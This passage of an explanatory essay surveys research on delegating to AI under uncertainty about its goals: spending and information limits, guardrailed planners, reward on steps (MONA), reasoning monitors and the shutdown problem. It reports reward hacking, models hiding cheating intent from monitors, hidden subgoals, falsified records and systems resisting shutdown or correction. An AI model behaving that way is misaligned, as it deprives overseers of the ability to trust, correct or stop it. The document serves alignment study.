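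Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's goals to differ from the principal's. They prove that the principal would delegate every decision only if she expects to agree with the agent once she learns its beliefs and goals. If learning them would lead her to prefer one action to another, the agent must have the same preference. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

Suppose that an agent with certain beliefs and goals would choose action B, and that a principal who knew it had them would prefer action A. The proof invents a choice she could face between two plans that are identical unless the agent has those beliefs and goals, in which case one plan leads to A and the other to B. She would expect to do worse by leaving this choice to the agent than by making it herself, so she isn't willing to delegate every decision.

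The principal doesn't have to know the agent's goals beforehand, but she has to expect to agree with them whatever they turn out to be. This standard is so strict that a disagreement worth a penny, with an agent that has only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, is enough to violate it. So the theorem shows only that the principal can't rule out losing on some decision, not that she would lose a lot by delegating everything.

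The theorem assumes that both parties choose whatever they expect to be best by their own goals, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals. It also assumes that the available actions include the invented plans, and that an agent with no preference between two actions might choose either. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the first assumption rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or vary with context. They reply that if delegation is this demanding with rational agents that people understand, it will be harder with opaque ones. This is a good defence of their pessimistic result, but not of their more optimistic result about particular contexts, because a principal who delegates there has to estimate how the agent will behave, and inconsistency makes that harder.

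### Delegating some decisions

A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The principal doesn't yet know the ticket's price, and she thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. She also believes the agent is far too cautious, and will put the chance of rain at 60 per cent if it is going to rain and at 40 per cent if it isn't.

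She should delegate whatever the price. The agent always buys below 40p and never buys above 60p, just as she would. Between those prices, it buys only when it is going to rain, which is better than anything she could do alone. Yet she and the agent still disagree. If the price were 90p and she learned that the agent's forecast was 60 per cent, she would know that rain was coming and want the ticket, but the agent would refuse it.

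For wider classes of decisions, the principal has to weigh how often each problem will arise and how well the agent will handle it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn this by trial and error. In their simulations, a standard learning rule always settled on the better choice if payoffs varied little. They accept that this is less useful when the stakes are high. If a system does well a thousand times and then causes a disaster, its payoffs vary widely, and the principal may not get another trial.

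### How a limit on losses can replace knowledge of goals

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and an ordinary mistake 0, and that a person working alone scores 0.6 on average. An AI is right 95 per cent of the time when it pursues the person's goal. In 10 per cent of cases it serves some other goal instead, at a loss of L. Delegation pays only if

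0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × L > 0.6

which means that L must be below 2.55. The person can delegate if the AI never does more damage in one case than two and a half correct decisions are worth.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the AI's other goal is. The AI might be favouring a supplier or trying to please a rival. The person doesn't need to find out the goal if she knows that she can't lose more than 2 in any single case, but she does need some idea of how often the AI pursues it. Even if these cases did no more harm than an ordinary mistake, delegation would stop being worthwhile once they made up more than about 37 per cent of all cases.

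Making the AI more accurate would help less than making it serve another goal less often. If it were always right when pursuing her goal, the highest acceptable loss would rise only from 2.55 to 3. If it served another goal in 5 per cent of cases instead of 10, the limit would rise to 6.05, and at 1 per cent to about 34. But if the loss in a single case could reach a million, the AI would have to serve another goal in fewer than about one in 2.9 million cases. The audits described earlier do not establish a rate anywhere near that low.

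The 10 per cent could instead be the probability that the AI has the wrong goal in every decision. The average result would be the same, but the losses would come together. Over a hundred decisions, the person would face a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 times L, and might want a lower limit if she couldn't survive that.

### Setting a limit when the agent's bias is unknown

Economists have long studied when a principal should delegate a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something different. In Herrmann and colleagues' summary, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that delegation becomes attractive when agents are well informed and aligned, and Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 how the best arrangement depends on the degree of alignment. Herrmann and colleagues object that these models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI.

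*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops that assumption. The main elements of its model can be illustrated by a building owner deciding how much to spend on a repair. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. An AI can see the right amount but wants to overspend by a fixed sum, called its bias. The owner's loss is the square of the error, measured in units of £1,000.

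If she decides alone, she should spend £500, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the AI decides freely, her loss is the square of its bias. So if she knew the bias was below about £289, she would rather let the AI decide freely than decide alone.

Now suppose that the bias is either £100 or £500, with equal probability, and the owner doesn't know which. She can set a spending limit that the AI can't exceed. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, provided the limit is at least as high as any possible bias, the best one is

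limit = 1 − √(m² + s²)

where m is the average bias and s² is its variance. Here m is 0.3 and s² is 0.04, so the limit is about £639. The owner's average losses under four arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The AI decides freely | 0.130 |
| The owner decides alone | 0.083 |
| The AI decides, with a limit of £639 | 0.057 |
| The owner learns the bias, then sets the limit | 0.046 |

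In this example, delegating without a limit is worse than not delegating, but delegating with a limit is better than both. Knowing the AI's bias would help more, because the owner could set the limit at £900 for the less biased AI and £500 for the other. But the single limit gives her about 70 per cent of the improvement she could get with that knowledge.

Someone delegating to an AI would gain nothing by asking about its bias. An AI that wanted to overspend by £500 would claim to want only £100, to get a looser limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in this model, offering the AI a menu of permissions never does better than setting one limit regardless of its bias.

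Tests are sometimes more useful than questions, because an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable systems are less biased, the owner can give looser limits to those that pass harder tests, and no system gains by failing on purpose. She then does as well as if she knew each system's abilities and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, she would want to give them tighter limits, but they could fail on purpose to get looser ones. Testing doesn't help in that case, so she should set the same limit for every system. Nobody knows which case would apply to a superintelligence, although the earlier result on incomplete goals is a reason to fear that more capable systems would be more biased.

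Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weaker AI that supervises a stronger one. The weaker AI can see the stronger one's bias but has an unknown bias of its own. They let the weaker AI choose from a set of reward schemes. If it misreports the stronger AI's bias, the scheme it picks will sometimes tempt the stronger AI into an extreme action that the weaker one would hate, so it does best to tell the truth. People then get exactly the action they want, provided they know an upper limit on the weaker AI's bias. Copying this design literally would be dangerous, because it discourages lying by leaving extreme actions available. It also relies on the stronger AI responding to rewards just as the model assumes.

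### Limiting what the agent knows

Fudenberg and Liang (2026) make a more pessimistic assumption in *Friend or Foe*. The AI either shares the principal's goal or tries to do as much harm as possible, and the principal doesn't know which. She weighs the best case against the worst instead of estimating how likely each is.

Suppose a treatment would help 400 of a hospital's 900 patients and harm the other 500. The hospital decides how many to treat, and the AI chooses which ones. If the hospital treats 400 and lets the AI use any information, a friendly AI will pick the 400 who benefit, for a score of +400. A hostile one will pick 400 of the others, for a score of −400. A cautious hospital that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would value this plan at −100, so it should treat nobody, which scores 0.

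The hospital can also restrict the AI's information. Suppose the hospital treats 150 people and gives the AI only data that can't show that any patient has less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. The data may still identify patients who are certain to benefit, so a friendly AI can score +150. The worst a hostile AI can do is choose patients with a one-in-three chance, of whom 50 benefit and 100 suffer, for a score of −50. With the same weights, the hospital values this arrangement at +25.

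Fudenberg and Liang prove that without restrictions on information, any improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. The restriction changes this because it withholds more of what a hostile AI needs than of what a friendly one needs. They also find that a principal should rely on the AI first for groups in which the treatment helps about half the patients. If it helps only one in ten, treating nobody is already the right choice for most of the group, so the AI can add less.

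A limit on information can hold no matter how intelligent the AI is, since nobody can extract from data what the data don't contain. But a hospital relying on such a limit has to know how much its data reveal, and the AI must have no other source. An AI that could look patients up elsewhere would get around the limit without breaking any rule about the hospital's records.

The hostile AI that Fudenberg and Liang consider may also be more dangerous than a misaligned AI is likely to be. A system with an unrelated goal wouldn't search for the patients it could harm most, although it might harm many of them as a side effect. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to later work.

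### Who can guarantee the limit

The owner's spending limit works because her bank will refuse a larger payment whatever the AI wants. People other than the owner may set such limits. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief on conflicts of interest in AI agents, notes that some agents stop for approval before each action while others complete whole tasks unsupervised. It describes this as a design choice. The developer, the company that deploys the agent or the user may make that choice, and whoever does may not bear the loss.

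Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has permission to do. Restricting permissions limits losses only if the agent can't get around the restrictions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around theirs. According to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, the people supposed to be monitoring them had little idea what was happening until well afterwards.

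An agent with wide reach can cause losses even if it obeys every limit it is given. A cap of £639 on each payment does not stop it from making a thousand payments, and a cap on total spending does not cover the damage from a contract it signs or an email it sends. The owner needs to limit every way the agent could cause a loss. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, she can impose such limits because the AI's actions all lie on a single scale, from spending less to spending more. For a superintelligence, she would have to list actions that perhaps nobody has thought of. The UK's AI Security Institute treats this as an open research problem, asking how well safety mechanisms would withstand actions that their designers didn't know an AI could take.

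An insurer could promise to pay for losses above some amount. That would protect the owner against a large repair bill, but would help little with a loss far larger than the insurer's assets. A government could reduce the worst possible loss by forbidding companies to give AI systems certain kinds of access, such as control of weapons, as long as the systems couldn't gain that access themselves.

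A principal can therefore delegate without knowing an agent's goals only while something outside the agent's control limits the damage. If the agent can remove that limit, the principal has to know whether it would want to. This requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, but much less than knowing all of them.

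## Controlling goals and subgoals instead of outputs

A principal who has to know something about an agent's goals could try to choose them. She could also leave its final goal alone and decide which subgoals it may pursue. Either approach would spare her from inspecting everything the agent does, but neither prevents every kind of harm.

### One task and three places to intervene

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to run a measles vaccination campaign in a remote province. The AI divides the job into 20 subgoals, such as listing the villages, hiring nurses and renting refrigerated vans. Each subgoal takes about 500 actions, mostly emails, bookings and payments, so the campaign takes about 10,000.

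Officials could check every action before the AI takes it. At one minute per action, they would need about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. They would have a good chance of catching a payment to the wrong account, which no list of subgoals would show. But if ten of the actions are harmful and officials recognise each one 95 per cent of the time, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of catching all ten. They could also approve every step of a plan they would have refused as a whole. Each of forty requests to borrow a hospital's spare refrigerator looks reasonable on its own, but together they could leave the province's hospitals with nowhere to keep blood.

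Approving the 20 subgoals would take ten hours, at half an hour each. An official can tell that a vaccination campaign needs vans but not a controlling share in the local newspaper. However, she approves only the result and doesn't see the 500 actions behind it. The AI might get the vans by outbidding the only company that delivers insulin.

Setting the terminal goal takes a single decision. A good goal covers all 10,000 actions, including those nobody would have thought to check, and it still applies when a bridge collapses and the AI has to make a new plan. But a mistake in the goal affects everything the AI does. If officials ask for as many recorded vaccinations as possible, the AI may find it easier to falsify records than to reach the children. Officials must also ensure that the AI adopts the goal they wrote, which ordinary training can't guarantee.

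Officials can combine these methods, for example by setting the goal, approving the subgoals and checking only large payments. How much checking they could safely skip depends on whether anyone can build a system that reliably pursues the goals people give it.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun wants engineers to write goals into the machine instead of hoping that training will produce them. His design has the kind of hard-wired goal that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum called a technological fantasy.

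LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described a system that plans by imagining the results of its actions. A world model predicts the state of the world after each action. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which he calls immutable, measure how dangerous each state along the way would be. The system compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the lowest total cost. For a sequence of T actions, that total is

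C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T), where s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, f is the world model, s_t is the state it predicts after that action, C is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs.

Suppose one of the campaign's vans can take a mountain road or a valley road. The task cost is the number of hours the van is late, and a guardrail adds a cost of 100 if the vaccine gets too warm. The world model predicts that on the mountain road the van will be one hour late and the vaccine will get too warm, for a total cost of 101. On the valley road, it predicts that the van will be three hours late but the vaccine will stay cold, for a total cost of 3. The system chooses the valley road, although nobody told it which road to take. Officials who wonder why can look at the costs, which they couldn't do if the goal were hidden in a trained network.

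Control engineers already use this method, which they call model predictive control. LeCun wants machines to learn the world model from video and other sensory data, and to predict only what is predictable. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

Long tasks also need hierarchical planning, because nobody can plan a trip from New York to Paris as a series of muscle movements. In LeCun's example, the upper level of the system plans to get to the airport and catch a flight. Being at the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. If the upper level predicts that its first step will lead to a state ŝ, the lower level chooses the h actions that minimise

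D(s_h, ŝ) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_h)

where D measures how far the state after those actions is from the subgoal. Guardrail costs apply at every level.

This should appeal to anyone who wants to approve subgoals, since the system has to produce them explicitly. But the subgoals are lists of numbers in a code the system has learned. An official would need a second program to translate each list into a picture or a sentence, and would have to trust that the translation was accurate.

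### What researchers have built so far

*VJEPA* (January 2026) described LeCun's hierarchical proposal as a blueprint that specified no training objective or learning algorithm. Researchers have since built working versions for small tasks.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests on a real robot arm that was given a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. A single-level planner never achieved this in 50 trials, because the arm first has to move away from its position in the picture to pick up the cup. A two-level planner, whose upper level supplied intermediate states as subgoals, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the cup and 60 per cent with a box. It opened or closed a drawer in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the single-level planner.

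LeCun helped develop a later version, which Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze in *H-JEPA* (2026). Planning on three levels raised the robot's success rate from 18 to 73 per cent and used less computing power than planning on one. With a fourth level, success fell to 63 per cent. Three levels did badly on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded examples were too short to train them. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on videos of real robots, comparing its plans with what a human operator had done, but they haven't yet let it control a physical robot.

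These experiments show that passing subgoals down can make a planner much more competent. They provide little evidence about safety, because the planners minimised only their distance from goals and subgoals, with no guardrail costs.

### Whether the guardrails would make it safe

LeCun said in his lecture that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction". The formula guarantees that the system will never choose a plan with a higher predicted total cost over one it has found with a lower total. Whether the chosen plan is safe depends on the predictions and the costs. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and learning the costs among the unsolved problems.

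A planner tends to find plans that exploit errors in its world model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that search in rounds. One of them considered 300 sequences of actions in each round, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and looked for improvements near them. On a task where a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, so between rounds 11 and 30 the plans got worse while the model predicted they were getting better.

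This happens because a low predicted cost can mean either that a plan is good or that the model is wrong about it. Suppose the model mistakenly gives a perfect score to one bad plan in 10,000. A planner that tries 300 bad plans at random has about a 3 per cent chance of finding such a plan. After 9,000 the chance is about 59 per cent, and the planner will choose the plan if it finds one. A more powerful search can therefore be more dangerous if the world model does not improve with it.

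The problem varies a lot between systems. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent. They also found a partial fix, in which a small network infers from the predicted states what actions would have led to them, and a plan gets a penalty if its actions don't match. This check raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent.

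Their experiments measured missed goals, not broken guardrails. But a guardrail cost is also calculated from the model's predictions, so a search for low costs could exploit errors in those predictions the same way. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) suggests retraining the model on situations the planner's searches lead to. That works well in a simulator, where disastrous plans can be tried without harm. On a real power grid, someone would have to find out what a plan does before the model could be retrained on it.

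A world model can also lack the information that a guardrail needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety program was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The program failed in 17 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary camera, but never failed when it also had a heat-sensing camera. In another test, the robot poured rice from an opaque bottle. The camera-only model predicted that a spill was unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one, because the camera images didn't show whether the bottle was full.

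The researchers could get better results by using the extra sensor during training, even if the robot later worked without it, but this made the robot more cautious. Someone still had to know that temperature mattered. Hierarchical planning adds another difficulty. The upper levels of the maze robot's world model kept its position but lost most of the detail about its legs, so a guardrail against a broken leg would do little there.

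Even with perfect predictions, a planner can break a guardrail when respecting it would bring a larger penalty. If a flood on the valley road would make the van 150 hours late, the mountain road has the lower total penalty, 101. The system will take that road and spoil the vaccine because it follows the formula. The ministry could raise the guardrail penalty to 1,000, but then a delay of 1,002 hours would have the same effect.

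*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with strict limits in simulated parking. A planner that added a large penalty whenever it predicted a collision still had unsafe episodes in 36.5 per cent of car trials, 41.7 per cent of trials with a lorry and trailer, and 12.5 per cent of trials in a more realistic setting. The paper's system first measured, on 1,000 recorded drives, how far the vehicle's real movements differed from the predictions. It then drew a margin of error around every planned path and accepted the path only if the whole margin was clear and the vehicle could still stop safely. It had no unsafe episodes in 288 trials and also parked successfully more often.

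This result supports a stricter version of LeCun's idea, in which a guardrail rules out plans instead of penalizing them. But no failures in 288 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the recorded ones, obstacles stay still while the vehicle carries out its plan, and the system detects every obstacle. A superintelligence that acted in ways nobody had tried before would fail to meet the first condition almost by definition.

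Guardrails for parking are also easy to write, because a collision can be defined geometrically. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that safety claims for such planners depend on learned costs and on whether the limits used in a test correspond to real hazards. Nobody has a formula for harm to a person, let alone for a society that people would want to live in. The earlier result about incomplete goals applies here too, since a planner will sacrifice whatever the costs leave out.

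LeCun answers that people have long experience of designing objectives for human and superhuman entities, because they make laws. He would also test systems in isolation and correct them by trial and error. He expects people to adjust the guardrails as machines progress from the intelligence of a rat to that of a dog or a crow (The Decoder, *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun*). This is consistent with his calling the guardrails immutable if he means that the machine can't change them.

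Gradual adjustment is a sensible plan for mistakes that show up in weaker systems and do limited damage. The comparison with law is less reassuring. Laws work partly because judges can decide that a clever scheme violates the spirit of a rule, whereas a planner applies its objectives exactly as written and searches for the easiest way to satisfy them. Companies do this with tax codes, and legislators spend years closing the loopholes.

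When a system knows that its predictions are unreliable, *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that it take smaller actions, make shorter plans, look at the situation again or switch to a fallback. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun said that an intelligent system should take an action with an uncertain result, observe what happens and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. He was talking about curiosity and science, not dangerous machinery, but a system that learned this way would need guardrails on its experiments, where its world model is least reliable.

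### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton for work on neural networks, would build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no preferences about what happens and would take no actions of its own.

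A Scientist AI could help people do research and also act as a guardrail for another system. For example, before the campaign AI borrowed a refrigerator, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would harm patients, and block the action if the estimate were too high. The threshold would have to be very strict for a long task. If each of 10,000 actions carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, officials should expect ten harmful actions. To keep the overall risk to about 1 per cent, they would have to block any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

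LeCun had argued almost the opposite in his 2024 lecture. He said that today's language models, which learn by predicting text, are uncontrollable because they have no objectives to satisfy. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n words stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets an average of one word in 10,000 wrong, a text of 10,000 words would be entirely correct only about 37 per cent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The second assumption is false for a model that can correct its mistakes. The objection also doesn't apply directly to Bengio's system, which would produce probabilities from explicit theories instead of writing a plan one word at a time.

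Another of LeCun's points is more of a problem for Bengio. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun explains that anyone with a good predictive model can search for the interventions that would bring about a chosen result. A Scientist AI would therefore contain much of what an objective-driven planner needs. Someone could ask it about thousands of plans and carry out the one most likely to make them rich, so its safety would depend partly on who could use it and how.

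Bengio's guardrail could also have the problem that Tian and colleagues found. A powerful planner that needs a low estimate of harm will search for plans that get one, including harmful plans the Scientist AI misjudges. Keeping the Scientist AI separate from the planner would help if the planner could consult it only a few times. The builders would also have to show that the trained Scientist AI had no goals, and current methods for examining a model can't establish this.

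### Command through subgoals in feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) presents a formal model of command through subgoals. It describes a hierarchy of programs that all learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. A manager gives the program below it a subgoal and rewards it for success. The lower program may in turn manage others.

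In their maze example, the manager at the top saw the whole maze as one square, its subordinates saw it as four, and each lower level saw it in finer detail. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring square or a search within the present one. The workers did not need to understand these orders at first, because they learned from their rewards what each one meant. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than a single program did.

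The hierarchy depends on two rules. Under the first, which Dayan and Hinton called reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for obeying, whether or not this helps the manager reach its own goal. A worker that disobeys gets no reward, even if its disobedience helps the manager. Under the second, information hiding, a manager knows only as much about the situation as it needs to choose its orders, and doesn't see how its workers carry them out.

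Reward hiding appeals to people who want to control a powerful system. A worker that earns its reward by renting vans has no stake in the vaccination campaign as a whole, so it has no reason to override an official even if it concludes that doing so would get more children vaccinated. But it also has no reason to report that the vans are useless because the road has closed.

Information hiding saves the manager's time but creates the blind spot from the campaign example. A worker told to rent vans gets the same reward whether it finds idle vans or takes them from the insulin company. It would learn to avoid the second method only if the manager's orders or rewards mentioned it. A capable worker might also learn to give the manager false evidence that it had rented the vans. This problem couldn't arise in the 1993 maze, because the program that gave the rewards tracked which square the worker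 was in.

### Rewarding steps in language models

Developers can apply a similar idea to language models by rewarding steps instead of results. If they reward only a correct final answer, bad reasoning that happens to reach it gets the same reward as good reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared these kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. They trained one grading model on whether final answers were correct, and another on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Each grader then picked the best of many solutions to the same problem. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the one trained on answers. At least in mathematics, where people can judge each step, feedback on steps can both improve results and make the reasoning easier to trust.

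A model rewarded for individual steps can still learn harmful plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn a first step that only serves to make cheating possible later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method to prevent this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step gets credit only for its own reward. An overseer provides the foresight by judging how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task.

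One experiment with MONA had a language model write tests for a computer program and then write the program, with a reward if the program passed. In a made-up example, suppose the model's programs pass thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training gives an average reward of 0.6 after thorough tests and 1 after trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. If an overseer who reads the tests scores thorough ones 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only needs to prefer good tests to bad ones, and doesn't have to suspect a plan to cheat.

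In the experiment, ordinary training did lead the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a model that processed loan applications learned under ordinary training to disguise and pass on personal information that it wasn't supposed to use. In the other, a small simulated agent was meant to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box so it could push in more. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

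The language-model experiments had only two steps and the simulated world was tiny, so they demonstrate a principle more than they provide evidence about powerful systems. MONA also doesn't prevent a harmful action that is rewarded within a single step. And it limits what a system can learn to plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. If the best first step in the vaccination campaign were one that no official would recognise as useful, the AI would never learn to take it. This limit would be acceptable for many jobs, but a developer competing to build the most capable system might not accept it.

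The overseer also has to give approval before seeing the outcome. An overseer who raised the score of an odd first step because the campaign later went well would restore the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

### Reading subgoals in written reasoning

Approving subgoals is useful only if overseers know what the subgoals are. Overseers can look for them in a language model's written reasoning, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

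In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating in many cases but stopped writing about it. Overseers who want to read a model's subgoals therefore have a strong reason not to penalise it for writing them down.

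Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The two studies may have got different results because they used different tasks. A model can use a hint without much thought, but it probably has to write down a complicated way of cheating to work it out. If so, written reasoning is most informative about subgoals that are difficult for the model, and it will become less informative as models manage harder things without writing.

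Written reasoning may not remain a reliable source of evidence about a model's subgoals. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning gave overseers less help in detecting misbehaviour. If a model's reasoning mentions an unapproved subgoal, that is still good evidence that the model has one, but the absence of any mention is now even weaker evidence that it has none.

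### Subgoals that combine, and subgoals nobody set

Suppose the officials could see every subgoal in the vaccination campaign. One is to list the households whose children have missed their vaccinations, so that nurses know where to go. Another is to publish the campaign's data every evening, so that donors can follow its progress. An official would probably approve each subgoal, but together they would put the names and addresses of families who refused the vaccine on the internet, where angry neighbours could find them.

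The AI need not have intended this, but one that did intend harm could divide its plan into parts that look innocent. Officials could check combinations of subgoals for harm, but there are many of them. Twenty subgoals make 190 pairs, which would take about 32 hours to check at ten minutes each. They also make 1,140 groups of three, which would take another 190 hours, longer than checking all 10,000 actions.

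A better method is to ask what the province would look like if the whole plan succeeded. LeCun's design does this in principle, since its guardrail costs apply to predicted states of the world rather than to individual subgoals. It would catch the published addresses if the world model tracked who could read the data and somebody had written a privacy guardrail. Officials could also make combinations less dangerous without foreseeing them, for example by keeping the list of households out of reach of the part of the system that publishes data.

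The list of approved subgoals may also be incomplete. A system can develop subgoals that nobody set, including convergent ones that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. The campaign AI might start renting extra computers to plan better. If it treats this as part of renting vans, or has learned that officials refuse such requests, it will not list the computers.

Officials can look for hidden subgoals by picking actions at random and asking which approved subgoal each one serves. If the AI uses 100 of its 10,000 actions for a hidden subgoal, a sample of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it needs only five actions, the chance is about 10 per cent. The officials also have to recognise the action, and a bill for computers can look like an ordinary expense. If they find an unapproved subgoal, they have to get the AI to give it up, which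 is easy only if the AI accepts correction.

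## Keeping the power to correct a system whose goals are unknown

If the AI running the vaccination campaign stopped whenever an official told it to, the official could end its secret computer rentals without finding out what the computers were for. Some researchers therefore want developers to aim first for a willingness to accept correction. Nayebi (2026) calls this a more "universally neutral" target than all human values. People who disagree about what an AI should do can still agree that they want to be able to stop it.

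### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible system and set four minimum conditions for one. The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the system repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

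Most goals would give an AI system a reason to resist being switched off or corrected, which becomes a problem once the system is capable of resisting. Suppose programmers told a system to maximise recorded vaccinations, and now realise they should have asked for as many immune children as possible. Changing the goal would lead to fewer records, so the system has a reason to keep the goal it has. Bostrom described this as a convergent subgoal. The system may understand what the programmers meant, but its goal is still to produce records. Soares and colleagues add that it would have a reason to make the programmers believe it already had the goal they wanted.

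If the programmers added a penalty for deception, the system would still gain by misleading them, so it would have a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty's definition didn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to run such a search even if everyone expects it to fail, so they want a system that has no reason to start one.

### Rewarding a system for shutting down

The simplest idea is to make shutting down worth the system's while. Suppose a system expects to score 10 by finishing its task, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press a button ordering it to shut down. They have promised it a reward for obeying. Before they decide, it can divert some effort from the task to influencing them, which would lower its task score to 9 and change the chance of a press to either 10 or 90 per cent. With these invented numbers, its expected scores are:

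| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The system does best by preventing the button press if the reward is too low, and by causing it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose, if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. In this example, a reward of exactly 10 removes both, because the system then has nothing to gain from influencing the programmers. But a system that does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

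*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a more general result, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Thornley wants a system that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorem makes six assumptions about the system. Its preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it treats equally good prospects as interchangeable. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

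Such a system will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. A competent system will usually expect to achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so Thornley's requirements are hard to meet together.

Even a system that obeys the button may not stop safely. The campaign AI might shut down and leave vans full of vaccine in the sun. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers can specify a safe shutdown, but they admit this is unrealistic. *Human Control* (2023) also distinguishes between an AI deciding to obey and the AI, along with any agents it has created, actually stopping.

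### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a machine might have an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot in the paper has the goal of giving a particular person what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

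Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +1 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −2. If it acts at once, it expects
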